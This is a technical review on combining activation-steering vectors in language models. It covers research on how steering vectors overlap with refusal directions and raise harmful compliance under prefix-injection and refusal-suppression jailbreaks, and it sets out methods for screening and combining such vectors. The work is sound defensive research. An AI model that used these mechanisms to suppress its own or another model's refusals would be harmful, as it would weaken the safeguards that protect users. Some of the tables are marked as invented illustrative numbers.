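The angle matters when a stack contains both a harmlessness vector and a refusal vector. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the angle between the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal at layer 27, and the pattern was similar in Qwen-2.5-7B. Adding both vectors at layer 12 of Llama would be close to adding the same vector twice, which risks overshoot and over-refusal. At layer 27, they would push in largely separate directions.

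### The refusal-overlap audit

The March 2026 audit by Li and colleagues provides the most direct evidence on what cosines predict about safety. They made vectors for nine traits and tested them on six models from three families. The traits included sycophancy, openness, self-awareness and hostility to LGBTQ rights, but not refusal itself.

The researchers applied each vector at strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and gave the models 100 harmful requests from a benchmark called JailbreakBench. They sent the requests in plain form and with two simple attacks. Prefix injection tells the model to begin its reply with a compliant sentence, and refusal suppression forbids apologies and words such as "cannot". For each vector, they calculated the average change in harmful compliance per unit of strength:

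safety effect = (harmful compliance at 1.5 − harmful compliance at −1.5) ÷ 3

They then compared this effect with each vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction, which they found using the method of Arditi and colleagues. Harmful compliance rose with vectors that pointed against the refusal direction and fell with vectors that pointed along it.

The traits' names were a poor guide to their effects. Steering towards coordination with other AIs made the models safer against attacks. Steering towards hostility to LGBTQ rights did too, but it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models. The self-awareness vector, which pointed against refusal, reduced those refusals.

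The next table shows how much of the variation in safety effect the cosine explained. Its last column shows how much the average change in harmful compliance shrank when the researchers removed each vector's component along the refusal direction.

| Model | Explained, plain requests | Explained, prefix injection | Explained, refusal suppression | Reduction after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3B | 66% | 2% | 88% | 11% |
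| Llama 7B | 90% | 87% | 94% | 25% |
| Gemma 7B | 85% | 87% | 64% | 15% |
| Qwen 7B | 92% | 85% | 88% | 20% |
| Qwen 14B | 61% | 91% | 98% | 20% |
| Qwen 32B | 84% | 88% | 91% | 19% |

Li and colleagues base their main result on prefix injection, where the cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation in five models and almost none in Qwen 3B. Under that attack, steering changed Qwen 3B's harmful compliance by only 1.4 percentage points on average, so there was little variation to explain. With the other two kinds of request, the cosine predicted the effect well on this model too.

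These figures are much higher than those in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, where angles explained at most 23% of the side effects. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues compared every vector with a direction they had chosen because it controlled refusal, then measured an outcome that depends on refusal. An angle between two arbitrary trait vectors has no such link to the outcome. Each percentage in the audit also comes from only nine vectors, and the researchers didn't test the fitted line on new vectors.

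The same difference in cosine can go with very different changes in harmful compliance, depending on the model and the kind of attack. Under prefix injection, a cosine lower by 0.1 went with about 19 points more harmful compliance per unit of strength on Qwen 32B, but less than 4 on Llama 7B. With plain requests, the increase on Qwen 32B was only about 3 points. A threshold that works for one model and one kind of attack could therefore be far too lax for another.

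### Why a strong predictor can be a weak cause

In the audit, removing the overlap removed only 11% to 25% of the safety effect, even though the cosine predicts that effect well. The reduction was consistent enough to show that the overlap causes some of the damage, but most of the damage had another cause.

The two results are compatible. Suppose five directions contribute equally to refusal, and any vector that opposes one of them opposes the other four by the same amount. A vector's cosine with any one direction then predicts the safety effect perfectly, but removing that direction eliminates only a fifth of the effect.

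Other measurements suggest that refusal involves several directions. Joad and colleagues built a refusal direction from harmful requests that the model refused and harmless ones that it answered. Versions built from small random samples of the same data were almost identical, with an average cosine of 0.96. But a direction built from refusals of harmless requests had a cosine of only about 0.10 with the original direction. A refusal direction can therefore be stable across samples and still miss part of what makes a model refuse.

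Li and colleagues suggest this as one reason why removing the component along the refusal direction worked only partly. They also suggest that later layers can recreate it. The edited vector has no component along the refusal direction at the layer where it is added, but later attention and MLP steps may turn some of it back into a push for or against refusal.

Reducing the cosine between two vectors can also damage the vectors. Kuli found the main direction shared by the four emotion vectors and removed it from each of them. Removing half of it improved steering towards anger from 26% to 40% of the score for real angry speech. When all of it was removed, the score fell to 2%, and the cosine between "angry" and "happy" went from 0.69 to −0.56.

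### Learning which component to remove

In August 2026, Li and Kasneci followed up the audit with a method called CAST, which learns a direction to remove instead of assuming that it is the refusal direction. For a steering vector v and a learned direction r of length 1, the edited vector is:

v* = v − (v·r)r, rescaled to the length of v

Training adjusts r so that the steered model is at least as likely as the unsteered one to start its reply to a harmful request with a refusal. It must also keep the model's output on prompts about the trait close to what the original vector produces, and it must not increase refusals of harmless requests. Whenever r breaks one of these two limits, training gives that limit more weight.

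The researchers trained a separate vector for each of three traits: self-awareness, power-seeking and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction). They trained on 1,844 harmful requests, some in one of three attack templates. They then tested the vectors on those attacks, on plain requests and on three attacks not used in training. Optimising one vector took about 90 minutes on a single GPU for the two smaller models. The table gives harmful compliance in percent, first as an average over traits and attacks and then for the worst combination.

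| Version | Qwen-7B: average / worst | Qwen-14B: average / worst | Llama-8B: average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 / 43.5 | 9.0 / 20.6 | 1.5 / 4.7 |
| Original vector | 35.0 / 63.5 | 26.8 / 59.5 | 12.5 / 51.2 |
| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 / 61.4 | 18.8 / 35.9 | 10.8 / 51.4 |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 / 29.5 | 7.5 / 20.3 | 2.3 / 8.3 |

Removing the learned direction lowered Llama-8B's worst case from about 51% to 8.3%, while removing the refusal direction left it unchanged. The edited vectors still had, on average, 105% of the original steering effect on Qwen-7B, 88% on Qwen-14B and 113% on Llama-8B. Refusals of harmless but alarming requests were at most 3.2 points above the unsteered level.

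Li and Kasneci conclude that the damage comes from a separable component of the vector. Their evidence that the damage is avoidable is stronger than their evidence for its source, because removing a learned direction can also add something new. For example, removing the component of (1, 0) along (0.6, 0.8) and rescaling gives (0.8, −0.6), which has a push along the second axis that the original lacked. Such an addition may partly explain why both Qwen models became safer than they were without steering. A simple added push towards refusal can't be the whole explanation, though, because the edited vectors also improved safety on those models when the researchers reversed the vectors' sign.

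Although the audit found that one direction is not enough, Li and Kasneci found that removing one was enough for the power-seeking vector on Qwen-7B, provided it was the right direction for that vector. Removing two learned directions lowered harmful compliance slightly more than removing one, but more than halved the intended effect. Removing four or eight gave no further gain in safety.

The best direction to remove differed between vectors. The directions learned for the three traits had cosines of 0.24 to 0.84 with one another. Removing their average from a sycophancy vector cut the vector's increase in harmful compliance from 10.6 points to 4.7, while removing a direction learned for that vector brought harmful compliance 5.5 points below the unsteered level. An engineer who screens a stack against one fixed refusal direction, or even a few, can therefore miss the direction that matters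 for a particular vector.

The same follow-up gives a reason to screen vectors that seem unrelated to safety. A vector for shorter answers raised Qwen-7B's harmful compliance by 8 points on average. The sycophancy vector raised it by 10.6 points while increasing sycophancy by only 0.05 on a ten-point scale, so a vector that barely changes its target behavior can still make the model less safe.

### Cumulative coherence

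Individual pairwise cosines are a poor guide to the total overlap in a stack of many vectors. A measure that adds them up comes from research on how models combine concepts. A model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the concepts' directions must overlap. In principle, the concepts present can still be identified if only a few are active at once, but noise makes this harder when their directions are similar.

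Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Concept Search*, tested whether this overlap predicts a model's mistakes. They start from local cumulative coherence. For a set of directions that matter to a given input, it is:

cumulative coherence = the largest value, over all directions i in the set, of the sum of |cos(i, j)| over the other directions j

The compositional interference score is the cumulative coherence divided by the number of directions. For two directions with a cosine of −0.3, the cumulative coherence is 0.3 and the score is 0.15. Global coherence, an older measure, is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions in the model, whether or not they matter to the input.

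One experiment used two-step questions such as "What year was *1984*'s author born?" The researchers kept only questions where the model could answer each step separately. They computed the score from an activation for each step, without using the combined question. When they grouped questions by score, the correlation between score and accuracy was −0.855 on Llama-3.2-3B. Grouping averages out much of the variation between questions, so the score predicts whether a single answer is correct less reliably than it predicts a group's accuracy.

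The score also predicted errors in small models trained to follow commands such as "jump twice", and in models asked for facts in different languages. It did better than the baseline in almost every case. One exception was Chinese questions on Qwen2.5-14B, possibly because Qwen's bilingual training lets it store facts directly in Chinese.

Raw activations predicted interference poorly because they clustered by features such as prompt type, and the angles mostly reflected those clusters. The researchers had to subtract each cluster's average first. They also used a tenth of the data to choose which layer to measure, so the method still requires testing some combinations.

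These experiments concern concepts that were already in the input, and Lu and colleagues didn't test steering vectors. The measure can still be computed for a stack, but it uses absolute values, so it treats cancellation and reinforcement alike. That difference is essential for steering. Suppose refusal and honesty have a cosine of −0.3, refusal and harmlessness 0.5, and honesty and harmlessness −0.1, and an engineer adds all three with a push of 8.

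| Vector | Sum of absolute cosines | Push along its direction in the stack |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.8 | 9.6 |
| Honesty | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| Harmlessness | 0.6 | 11.2 |

The cumulative coherence is 0.8, which is the refusal vector's sum. But the honesty vector, which has the smallest sum, loses 40% of its push, while the other two vectors gain. Cumulative coherence gives a single figure for comparing candidate sets, and the signed sums show which vector is at risk of being weakened.

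*Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (2026) makes a more general objection, that coherence ignores how often two features are active together. Features that are never active together can't interfere, whatever the angle between them. The objection matters less for steering vectors added to every token, since those are always active together, but it does apply to a steering vector's overlap with the model's own features. For example, an honesty vector that opposes refusal may do no visible harm on ordinary questions, where the model has no reason to refuse, but a great deal of harm on dangerous ones.

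### When the screen should raise an alarm

None of these studies sets a threshold for a safe cosine, and the differences between models in the audit suggest that no single threshold would work. An engineer can set alarms from measurements of the model in question. Four results call for a change to the stack, or at least for testing the affected vectors together before anything else:

- The predicted push along a safety vector's direction falls to a strength that was too weak on its dose-response curve, or rises to one that caused over-refusal or incoherent text.
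- Two vectors are about as similar to each other as each is to a version of itself built from different data.
- Any vector, including one for style, has a negative cosine with the refusal direction that is clearly larger than the model's own chance level.
- A pair of vectors is nearly orthogonal at one steered layer and strongly opposed at another.

A stack that triggers an alarm may still work, because the model may tolerate the overlap between two vectors. If it doesn't, there are several methods for correcting the overlap.

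Passing the screen is weaker evidence than failing it, because orthogonal vectors can still interact in later layers and a single refusal direction leaves out much of what controls refusal. In the audit, Li and colleagues removed the refusal component from every vector, so each had a cosine of exactly zero with the refusal direction and would have passed the screen. On Qwen 14B under prefix injection, those vectors still changed harmful compliance by an average of 17 percentage points, compared with 21 before the removal.

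## Check for interactions that angles miss

Two steering vectors can be orthogonal and still weaken each other's effects. The cosine between them helps predict spillover, but interaction depends on how adding one vector changes the model's response to the other. A short derivation separates spillover from interaction.

### Deriving spillover and interaction

Let g(h) be an outcome score that depends on the activation h at the steered layer, such as the log-odds that the model refuses. An engineer adds au and bv, where u and v have length 1, so a and b are the distances moved. The gradient ∇g lists how fast the score changes as each entry of h changes. The matrix of second derivatives, H, lists how fast those rates themselves change. For small moves:

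g(h + au + bv) ≈ g(h) + a(∇g·u) + b(∇g·v) + ½a²(uᵀHu) + ½b²(vᵀHv) + ab(uᵀHv)

Setting a or b to zero gives the score with only one vector. Putting the four scores into the definitions of spillover and interaction gives:

spillover of v = b(∇g·v) + ½b²(vᵀHv)

interaction = ab(uᵀHv)

For small b, the spillover is mostly its first term, b times the slope of the score along v. All the other terms cancel out of the interaction.

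The cosine of u and v matters for spillover when the score's gradient points the same way as u. The score's slope along v is then the gradient's length times that cosine. This is probably why cosines with the refusal direction predicted harmful compliance so well in the refusal-overlap audit.

The interaction term uᵀHv is a multiple of the cosine only in special cases, such as when the score curves equally in every direction or depends only on the component along u. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) found that curvature was far from equal in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They estimated the curvature of a score based on the first token of the reply, for four behaviours at three layers each. The strongest curvature was between 50 and 3,727 times the weakest.

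The cosine can be badly misleading when a score multiplies two numbers. Suppose an activation (x, y) has a score of x × y and starts at (1, 1), where the score is 1. Each vector moves the activation by 2.

| Vectors | Cosine | Score with first alone | Score with second alone | Score with both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 | +4 |
| (1, 0) and (1, 0) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 |

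The orthogonal vectors interact strongly, while the identical ones don't interact at all. Products like this are common in language models. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes how the MLP in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models computes two lists of numbers from the activation and multiplies them entry by entry. If one vector changes the first list and the other changes the second, the product contains a term that neither vector produces alone.

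### Where the approximation fails

The expansion holds only for small moves, and steering strengths are often large. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly two models preferred a target concept as steering strength rose. The log-odds grew linearly at first, then bent and flattened. Derivatives taken at the unsteered activation describe the linear part but can't predict where the curve will flatten.

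An exact version of the interaction formula exists for moves of any size. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, derived it for activation patching, where researchers replace one component's output with its output on a different prompt. The same algebra applies to any two additions to an activation:

interaction = ab(uᵀH̄v)

H̄ is the average of H over the parallelogram whose corners are h, h + au, h + bv and h + au + bv, so the interaction can't exceed a × b × the strongest curvature in that region. The interaction is zero if the effect of one vector on the score never depends on the other.

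Vaidvanathan and colleagues also tested transformers produced by Tracr, a compiler that turns a written program into a transformer's weights and gives each of the program's variables its own orthogonal directions in the residual stream. In 99 of 129 such models, every interaction was practically zero. In the other 30, some were not. According to their analysis, this can happen only where an operation uses two changed quantities at once, for example to compare two counts. Orthogonal variables can therefore still interact when a later step uses both.

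The expansion is still useful for outcomes where the unsteered model is already near its best, such as coherence. Xu and colleagues found that the model's ability to give a valid answer generally peaked near a strength of zero. At a peak the gradient is zero, so only the curvature terms remain. If two vectors each lower coherence by 1 point alone, then under the second-order formula they could together lower it by anywhere from 0 to 4 points, depending on uᵀHv, and testing each vector alone can't narrow that range.

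It also explains why the interaction depends on the measurement scale. If a team converts the score g to a percentage φ(g), the interaction becomes:

ab[φ′(uᵀHv) + φ″(∇g·u)(∇g·v)]

φ′ and φ″ are the slope and curvature of the conversion. The second term can be large even when H is zero, so two vectors whose effects add up exactly in log-odds can seem to interact in percentages.

Finally, g depends on the prompt, so positive interactions on some prompts and negative ones on others can cancel out in the average.

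### A worked example: normalisation

Normalization is one cause of interaction, and it is present in nearly every layer. *Angular Steering* (2025) notes that Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 rescale the activation with RMSNorm before each attention and MLP step. This doesn't change the residual stream, but attention and the MLP receive a rescaled copy that always has about the same length. A vector's influence on them therefore depends on its size relative to the whole activation.

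In this example, an activation has length 10, two steering vectors each have strength 8, and all three are at right angles to one another. For simplicity, the operation rescales to length 1.

First vector alone: 8 ÷ √(10² + 8²) = 0.62

Both vectors: 8 ÷ √(10² + 8² + 8²) = 0.53

Adding the second vector reduces the first vector's share by 15%. The second vector alone contributes nothing along the first, so none of this reduction is spillover. The cosine between them is also zero, so the pair would pass any screen based on angles.

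The loss depends on how large the vectors are compared with the activation:

| Length of activation | First vector's share alone | With a second vector | With a second and a third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| 40 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.19 |

*Angular Steering* reports that activation norms tend to grow with depth. Steering at the same strengths therefore usually causes less crowding in later layers, but it also has less influence there.

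With two vectors, the engineer can restore both shares to 0.62 by raising both strengths from 8 to 13.3, but this lowers the original activation's share to 0.47, compared with 0.78 for one vector at strength 8. With three orthogonal vectors, no strengths can give each of them a share of 0.62, because the squares of all the shares must add up to 1 and those three squares alone would add up to about 1.15.

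This example also shows that the second-order formula can miss an interaction. Here uᵀHv is exactly zero at the unsteered activation, so the formula predicts none. The loss comes entirely from higher-order terms, which only the averaged H̄ captures.

Work on real models supports the mechanism, though not these particular numbers. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) traced a steering vector's weak effect in Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the normalisation at the start of the next layer. Training the vector to act just after that step restored most of the lost performance. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) describes the crowding effect in a video generator, where one unusually large entry in an activation shrinks the share of all the others.

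### A stack as a restricted merge

The same derivation applies to merged weights. Let G be the outcome as a function of the model's weights, and add task vectors τ₁ and τ₂ with strengths α and β. The interaction is approximately αβ(τ₁ᵀKτ₂), where K is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the weights. Weight disentanglement requires this term to be zero on each task's inputs. The formula is also consistent with the mergeability study, in which gradients predicted success better than angles did.

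Steering is itself a weight edit. Xu and colleagues write a linear step in a model as Wh + c, where W is a weight matrix, h is the step's input, and c is a bias, a list of numbers that stays the same for every input. Adding a steering vector v with strength m gives Wh + (c + mv), which is the same step with a different bias.

| Edit | New output | Change in the activation |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | Wh + (c + mv) | mv, the same for every input |
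| LoRA | (W + mΔW)h + c | mΔWh, which depends on the input |
| Fine-tuning weights and bias | (W + mΔW)h + (c + mΔc) | m(ΔWh + Δc), which depends on the input |

Adding two constant vectors at the same layer changes the bias to c + au + bv. This is equivalent to Task Arithmetic with task vectors that are zero except in that bias. The equivalence requires adding the vectors at every token, so it doesn't hold for gating. Removing or setting a component depends on the activation, so it also changes W.

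A difference of means is, in one sense, the best constant bias to add. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (Mazzawi, Dherin and colleagues, 2025) starts from a proof that changes to a block's bias and weights can reproduce the effect of an instruction, if the changes may differ from token to token. The constant bias that comes closest, by least squares, is the average shift in activations, which leaves out whatever varies from token to token.

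*First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much is lost under the restriction. The researchers fine-tuned three models, one each to use analogies, bullet points and archaic language, and took a Taylor expansion of the merged model's activations in the strengths of the task vectors. They averaged the first-order terms over prompts to get one steering vector per behaviour. They then tested every combination of behaviours and counted how often the output showed each intended behaviour.

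| Method | Where it acts | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | One layer | 27.4% |
| Steering vectors from Task Arithmetic | One layer | 42.6% |
| Steering vectors from a merge trained for low curvature | One layer | 46.4% |
| Task Arithmetic merge | All layers | 78.2% |

The merge edits every layer and its effect can depend on the input, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these two advantages. The low-curvature merge adds a learned correction to the weights for each combination of behaviours, scaled by the product of those behaviours' strengths. This has the same form as the interaction term ab(uᵀHv). The correction raised the steering score by 9.3 points on Qwen2.5-VL-3B but by only 1.8 and 0.2 on the other two models.

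### What does not carry over from merging

Electing a sign for each entry, as TIES does, makes little sense for steering vectors, because it can create interference between vectors that had none. Take u = (1, 2) and v = (2, −1), which are orthogonal. Their sum, (3, 1), pushes along each vector by 2.24, as far as that vector would alone. The second entries have opposite signs, so electing a sign would drop the −1 and leave (3, 2). The push along u would then rise to 3.13 and the push along v would fall to 1.79.

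The entrywise products of two orthogonal vectors sum to zero, so if the vectors share any non-zero entries, some of those entries must have opposite signs. This is also true of task vectors, but most of a task vector's updates are redundant, so a merge can often drop some without much harm. Even then, dropping them may not help. In tests by Kunda and colleagues, TIES merges averaged 60.9%, far below the 78.2% of plain addition.

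Task vectors can also overlap less because weight space has far more dimensions than activation space. A model with 8 billion parameters has 8 billion weight dimensions, while its activations may have only 4,096. By the 1/√d rule, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.00001 in weight space and 0.016 in activation space.

A weight edit can also be selective, which matters more for safety. It changes a layer's output by ΔWh, which is small when the input h lacks the pattern that ΔW responds to, so a task vector for recognising cars can have little effect on how the model processes photographs of digits. A constant steering vector is added at the same strength to every token, so any selectivity has to come from later layers or from gating. Findings that task vectors merge with little interference are therefore weak evidence that steering vectors will too.

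### Orthogonal directions in later layers

Ogasawara and colleagues prove that, after orthogonalising, an engineer can set each component to any value, in any order, without overwriting the others. The proof covers only the layer where the engineer steers.

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found that removing either of two refusal directions changed how strongly the model represented the other in later layers, even though the directions were at right angles. One was the usual difference-of-means direction, and they found the other by gradient descent. They removed one direction at a time while the model processed 128 harmful instructions, and tracked the cosine between the other direction and the activation at every layer.

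They propose a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the other's cosine with the activations unchanged at every layer they examine:

cos(activation, u) is the same with v removed as without, and cos(activation, v) is the same with u removed as without

The test compares activations at each layer, so it detects effects produced by earlier non-linear steps. Wollschläger and colleagues penalized violations of the standard in their search and found several refusal directions that nearly met it. Each further direction had a weaker effect on refusal, but removing several together had more effect than removing one, so they probably act through different mechanisms.

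The standard covers only the removal of directions, so a pair that passes might still interact when an engineer adds vectors instead. It also concerns how strongly the model represents a direction, rather than how the model behaves. An engineer building a stack should therefore repeat the comparison with the operation and strengths that the stack will use.

### How many directions control refusal

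Wollschläger and colleagues also found cones with up to five dimensions in which the directions they sampled generally controlled refusal. Larger models seemed to support cones with more dimensions.

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) tested whether one, two, three or five directions are enough to control refusal reliably, both by adding them and by removing them, on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-3B. One direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training, and using more helped little. Even five were not enough for refusals in general, such as declining to explain nuclear fusion because the system prompt forbids all answers. On Qwen, removing three or more directions also began to damage coherence.

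The two papers are compatible because one direction can be enough to control safety refusals even if many others would also work. Wang and colleagues found that distinct directions could work about equally well. When interventions are stacked, the number of directions that can affect refusal matters more than the number needed to control it. With extra refusal directions, the gradient of the refusal score in the derivation doesn't point exactly along u, so a cosine of zero doesn't guarantee zero spillover.

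Wang and colleagues tested only two fairly small models with 50 prompts per setting, so the exact counts may not hold elsewhere. But the contrast between safety refusals and general ones appeared in both models, and directions from safety refusals did little to suppress general refusals in either. This gives a team reason to test the two kinds of refusal separately.

### When many features combine

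Interactions can also arise through features that neither vector is meant to change. Suppose a later layer has a feature that stays inactive until its input exceeds 2, and its direction lies midway between two orthogonal steering vectors. Each vector, added with strength 2, gives the feature an input of 1.41, so neither activates it alone, but together they activate it with an input of 2.83. The second-order formula also fails to predict this, because the feature's output has zero slope and curvature below the threshold.

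Zhou (2026), in *Structural Instability of Feature Composition*, builds a theory from this kind of threshold. Because a model's features overlap, any combination of them points slightly along or against many inactive ones. These positive and negative overlaps would cancel on average in a linear system, but ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, keeps only the positive ones. If the overlaps follow a bell curve around zero with standard deviation σ, their average after ReLU is about 0.4σ. Zhou argues that this drift grows as more features combine, until at a critical number the model can no longer separate the intended features from the rest.

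The theory predicts an abrupt collapse, and Zhou reports a matching pattern for features from a vision-language model shown pictures of simple coloured shapes. Correlated features, such as colours and shapes that often occur together, collapsed sooner than random ones would. Safety vectors also tend to be correlated, which is a reason to be careful with them.

The theory makes it plausible that a stack of vectors could fail suddenly as it grows, but engineers can't use it to predict how many vectors are too many. The critical number is a fraction of the model's dimensions, so for a stack of three vectors the relevant count would be the number of features in each vector, which is hard to measure. The link between the drift and the collapse is also partly heuristic, Zhou did not test safety steering, and many current models use smoother operations than ReLU.

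### Estimate the cross term

The most direct check is to run each prompt four times (once unsteered, once with each vector alone and once with both together) and calculate the interaction from the four scores.

Refusal rates are a poor choice for g at this stage because they are noisy. If each of the four rates came from a separate sample of 500 prompts and was near 80%, the interaction would have a standard error of about 3.6 percentage points. A better score is the log-probability of starting the reply with a refusal minus that of starting it with compliance. The engineer can compute it from the model's output probabilities without generating any text, so token sampling adds no noise. This score covers only the start of the reply, so it can't replace tests of complete answers.

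The engineer should run this at the planned strengths on harmful, adversarial and harmless prompts, and look at individual prompts as well as averages. Repeating it at lower strengths shows whether the second-order formula applies. If it does, halving both strengths divides the interaction by four. One halving isn't enough to confirm this. In the normalisation example, going from strength 8 to 4 divides the loss by 4.1, which seems to fit the formula, but going from 4 to 2 divides it by 6.3.

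If there are many candidate partners for v, gradients make a cheaper first pass:

Hv ≈ [∇g(h + δv) − ∇g(h − δv)] ÷ 2δ

δ is a small step. Once the engineer has Hv, its product with any vector u gives uᵀHv, so two gradient calculations per prompt cover every partner. Azizi and colleagues used 12 prompts and 40 calculations of this kind per layer, which took about 40 seconds on one GPU. This pass can rank pairs for testing, but it can't clear them. Around the unsteered activation it would report zero for the normalisation example.

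With three vectors, there are three pairwise interactions to check and one three-way interaction, which is what remains of the combined effect after subtracting the separate effects and the pairwise interactions. Measuring all of these takes eight runs per prompt, one for each combination of vectors, including none.

### Track projections through later layers

The four-run score shows that two vectors interact, but not where. To find out, the engineer can follow each vector's effect through the model:

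1. Build a separate read-out vector for the behaviour at every later layer, for example by taking a difference of means there.
2. Run the model on the same text with no steering, with each vector alone and with both.
3. At each layer, subtract the unsteered activation from the steered one and project the difference onto that layer's read-out vector.
4. Compare the projection for the vector alone with the projection for the full stack, after subtracting what the other vector produces alone.

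The separate read-outs are necessary because steering directions rotate with depth. In the four models tested in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026), the cosine between a steering direction and its counterpart two layers away was typically about 0.5, and at eight layers away it was close to chance. Projecting onto the original vector at every layer would make almost any effect seem to fade.

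If the read-outs for different behaviours overlap, the engineer should orthogonalise them before projecting. *GEMS* (2026) did this for three vectors with cosines of 0.74 to 0.87, because a push along their shared component would otherwise have counted as a success for all three.

These invented numbers show a refusal vector added at layer 14, with and without an orthogonal honesty vector:

| Layer | Refusal projection, refusal vector alone | With both vectors, after subtracting the honesty vector's own effect |
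|---|---|---|
| 14 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 18 | 9.5 | 9.2 |
| 22 | 12.0 | 8.4 |
| 26 | 13.1 | 8.9 |

The vectors don't interfere where the engineer adds them, and most of the loss arises between layers 18 and 22. The engineer could then move the honesty vector to a layer after 22 and repeat the four runs. It would also help to record each projection divided by the activation's length, which shows the crowding that normalisation causes even when the raw projection is unchanged. A steady projection doesn't prove that refusal is intact, because refusal may also depend on directions that the read-out misses.

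## Choose a way to combine the vectors

In an early test of steering with several vectors at once, summing the vectors mostly failed, but adding each one at a different layer worked better. In *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, Van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) made vectors for five behaviours of Llama 2 7B Chat: myopia (preferring quick rewards), wealth-seeking, political sycophancy, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. They asked the model two-choice questions and counted the answers that matched each behaviour.

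They first combined all five vectors into one, which they added or subtracted at layer 15. They tried sums and averages, with tuned and equal strengths. Only myopia kept a substantial effect in the intended direction. No combination moved wealth-seeking much. Adding the combined vector generally lowered the score for opposition to immigration, which it should have raised.

They then spread the vectors over layers 11 to 15, one per layer. Myopia and wealth-seeking now responded about as strongly as they had alone. The effects on agreeableness and opposition to immigration were weaker and less stable than before, and at low strengths agreeableness moved in the wrong direction. Sycophancy didn't respond, but its vector hadn't worked alone either. At moderate strengths, the model's accuracy at predicting ordinary text fell by only a couple of percentage points.

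Researchers have since proposed more elaborate methods. They differ mainly in which vector loses effect when two of them conflict, and by how much.

### Plain sums and equal lengths

The plain sum adds every vector at one layer:

h′ = h + s₁u₁ + s₂u₂ + … + sₙuₙ

Each u is a steering vector scaled to length 1, and each s is the size of its push. Summing the scaled vectors is the counterpart of Task Arithmetic, and averaging them is the same operation with every s divided by n. The sum needs no training, and an engineer can add or drop a vector at any time. It fails when the vectors oppose one another or when one push is much larger than the rest. In the earlier example of a refusal vector and an honesty vector with a cosine of −0.3, the sum reduces each push from 8 to 5.6.

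Equalising the lengths prevents a long vector from dominating:

h′ = h + α(u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ)/n

The engineer now has only one strength, α, to tune. TIES doesn't equalize lengths in this way, and it gives larger updates more weight in its sign elections. Equalizing the lengths doesn't change the angles between the vectors, however, so the refusal and honesty vectors still cancel by 30%. Dividing by n also shrinks each vector's contribution as more vectors are added, unless the engineer raises α.

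### Separate layers in two studies

Adding each vector at its own layer resembles DARE, which spreads tasks over different parameters so that their updates rarely overlap. The separation is less complete for steering, because the residual stream carries the first vector into the layer where the engineer adds the second. Two studies from 2026 reached different conclusions about how well adding vectors at separate layers works.

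In *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026) made vectors for 36 writing preferences, including sarcasm, rhyme and a formal tone. They tuned each vector alone on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, choosing the layer and strength that expressed the trait most strongly while keeping average coherence at or above 75 out of 100. They then applied the vectors in pairs. The table shows how far the average trait score, also out of 100, fell compared with using the same vectors alone.

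| Method | Llama: change in trait score | Llama: coherence | Qwen: change in trait score | Qwen: coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalised | −15.7 | 56.0 | −28.5 | 36.8 |
| Separate layers | −18.9 | 47.7 | −26.6 | 40.5 |
| Average of the tuned vectors | −19.9 | 65.0 | −29.9 | 47.9 |
| Equal lengths, layer 16 | −25.7 | 94.5 | −40.1 | 97.0 |
| Equal lengths, layer 20 | −22.7 | 87.6 | −20.1 | 75.9 |

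Every method lost trait expression, and only giving the vectors equal lengths kept coherence above 75. Applying the vectors at separate layers had no clear advantage. Orthogonalising them lost the least trait expression on Llama, but it beat separate layers by 3.2 points, which is about the size of the standard errors. The methods in the first three rows also overlap, because the researchers orthogonalised or averaged two vectors only if both worked best at the same layer. For all other pairs, those two methods also applied the vectors at separate layers.

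Giving the vectors equal lengths probably kept the text coherent because the method steered more gently. Subbiah and colleagues set α to twice the average length of the vectors at that layer, so each vector in a pair received a push of one average length. When they tuned each vector on its own, they allowed strengths of up to 5.5 times its length. With four vectors and the same α, each push is half as large as in a pair, which would explain why coherence rose as they added traits. On email and summary tasks, most methods showed no trait expression, or a negative score, once four vectors were active.

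Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, 2026) were more successful. They steered four Llama and Qwen models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using vectors for the language of the reply, for conciseness and for a behaviour related to refusal. They scaled each vector to length 1 and added it at the layer where it worked best alone. In Llama-3.1-8B, that was layer 6 for language and layer 14 for the other two, so combining all three meant adding the language vector at layer 6 and a plain sum of the other two at layer 14.

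They scored each stack by the harmonic mean of its success on each behaviour and the relevance of its replies. A harmonic mean is pulled towards its lowest input, so scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3 give 0.54, compared with an ordinary average of 0.70. On all four models, the language and refusal-related vectors together scored higher than a prompt that asked for the same behaviours, as did all three vectors together. The language and conciseness vectors together generally scored lower than the prompt.

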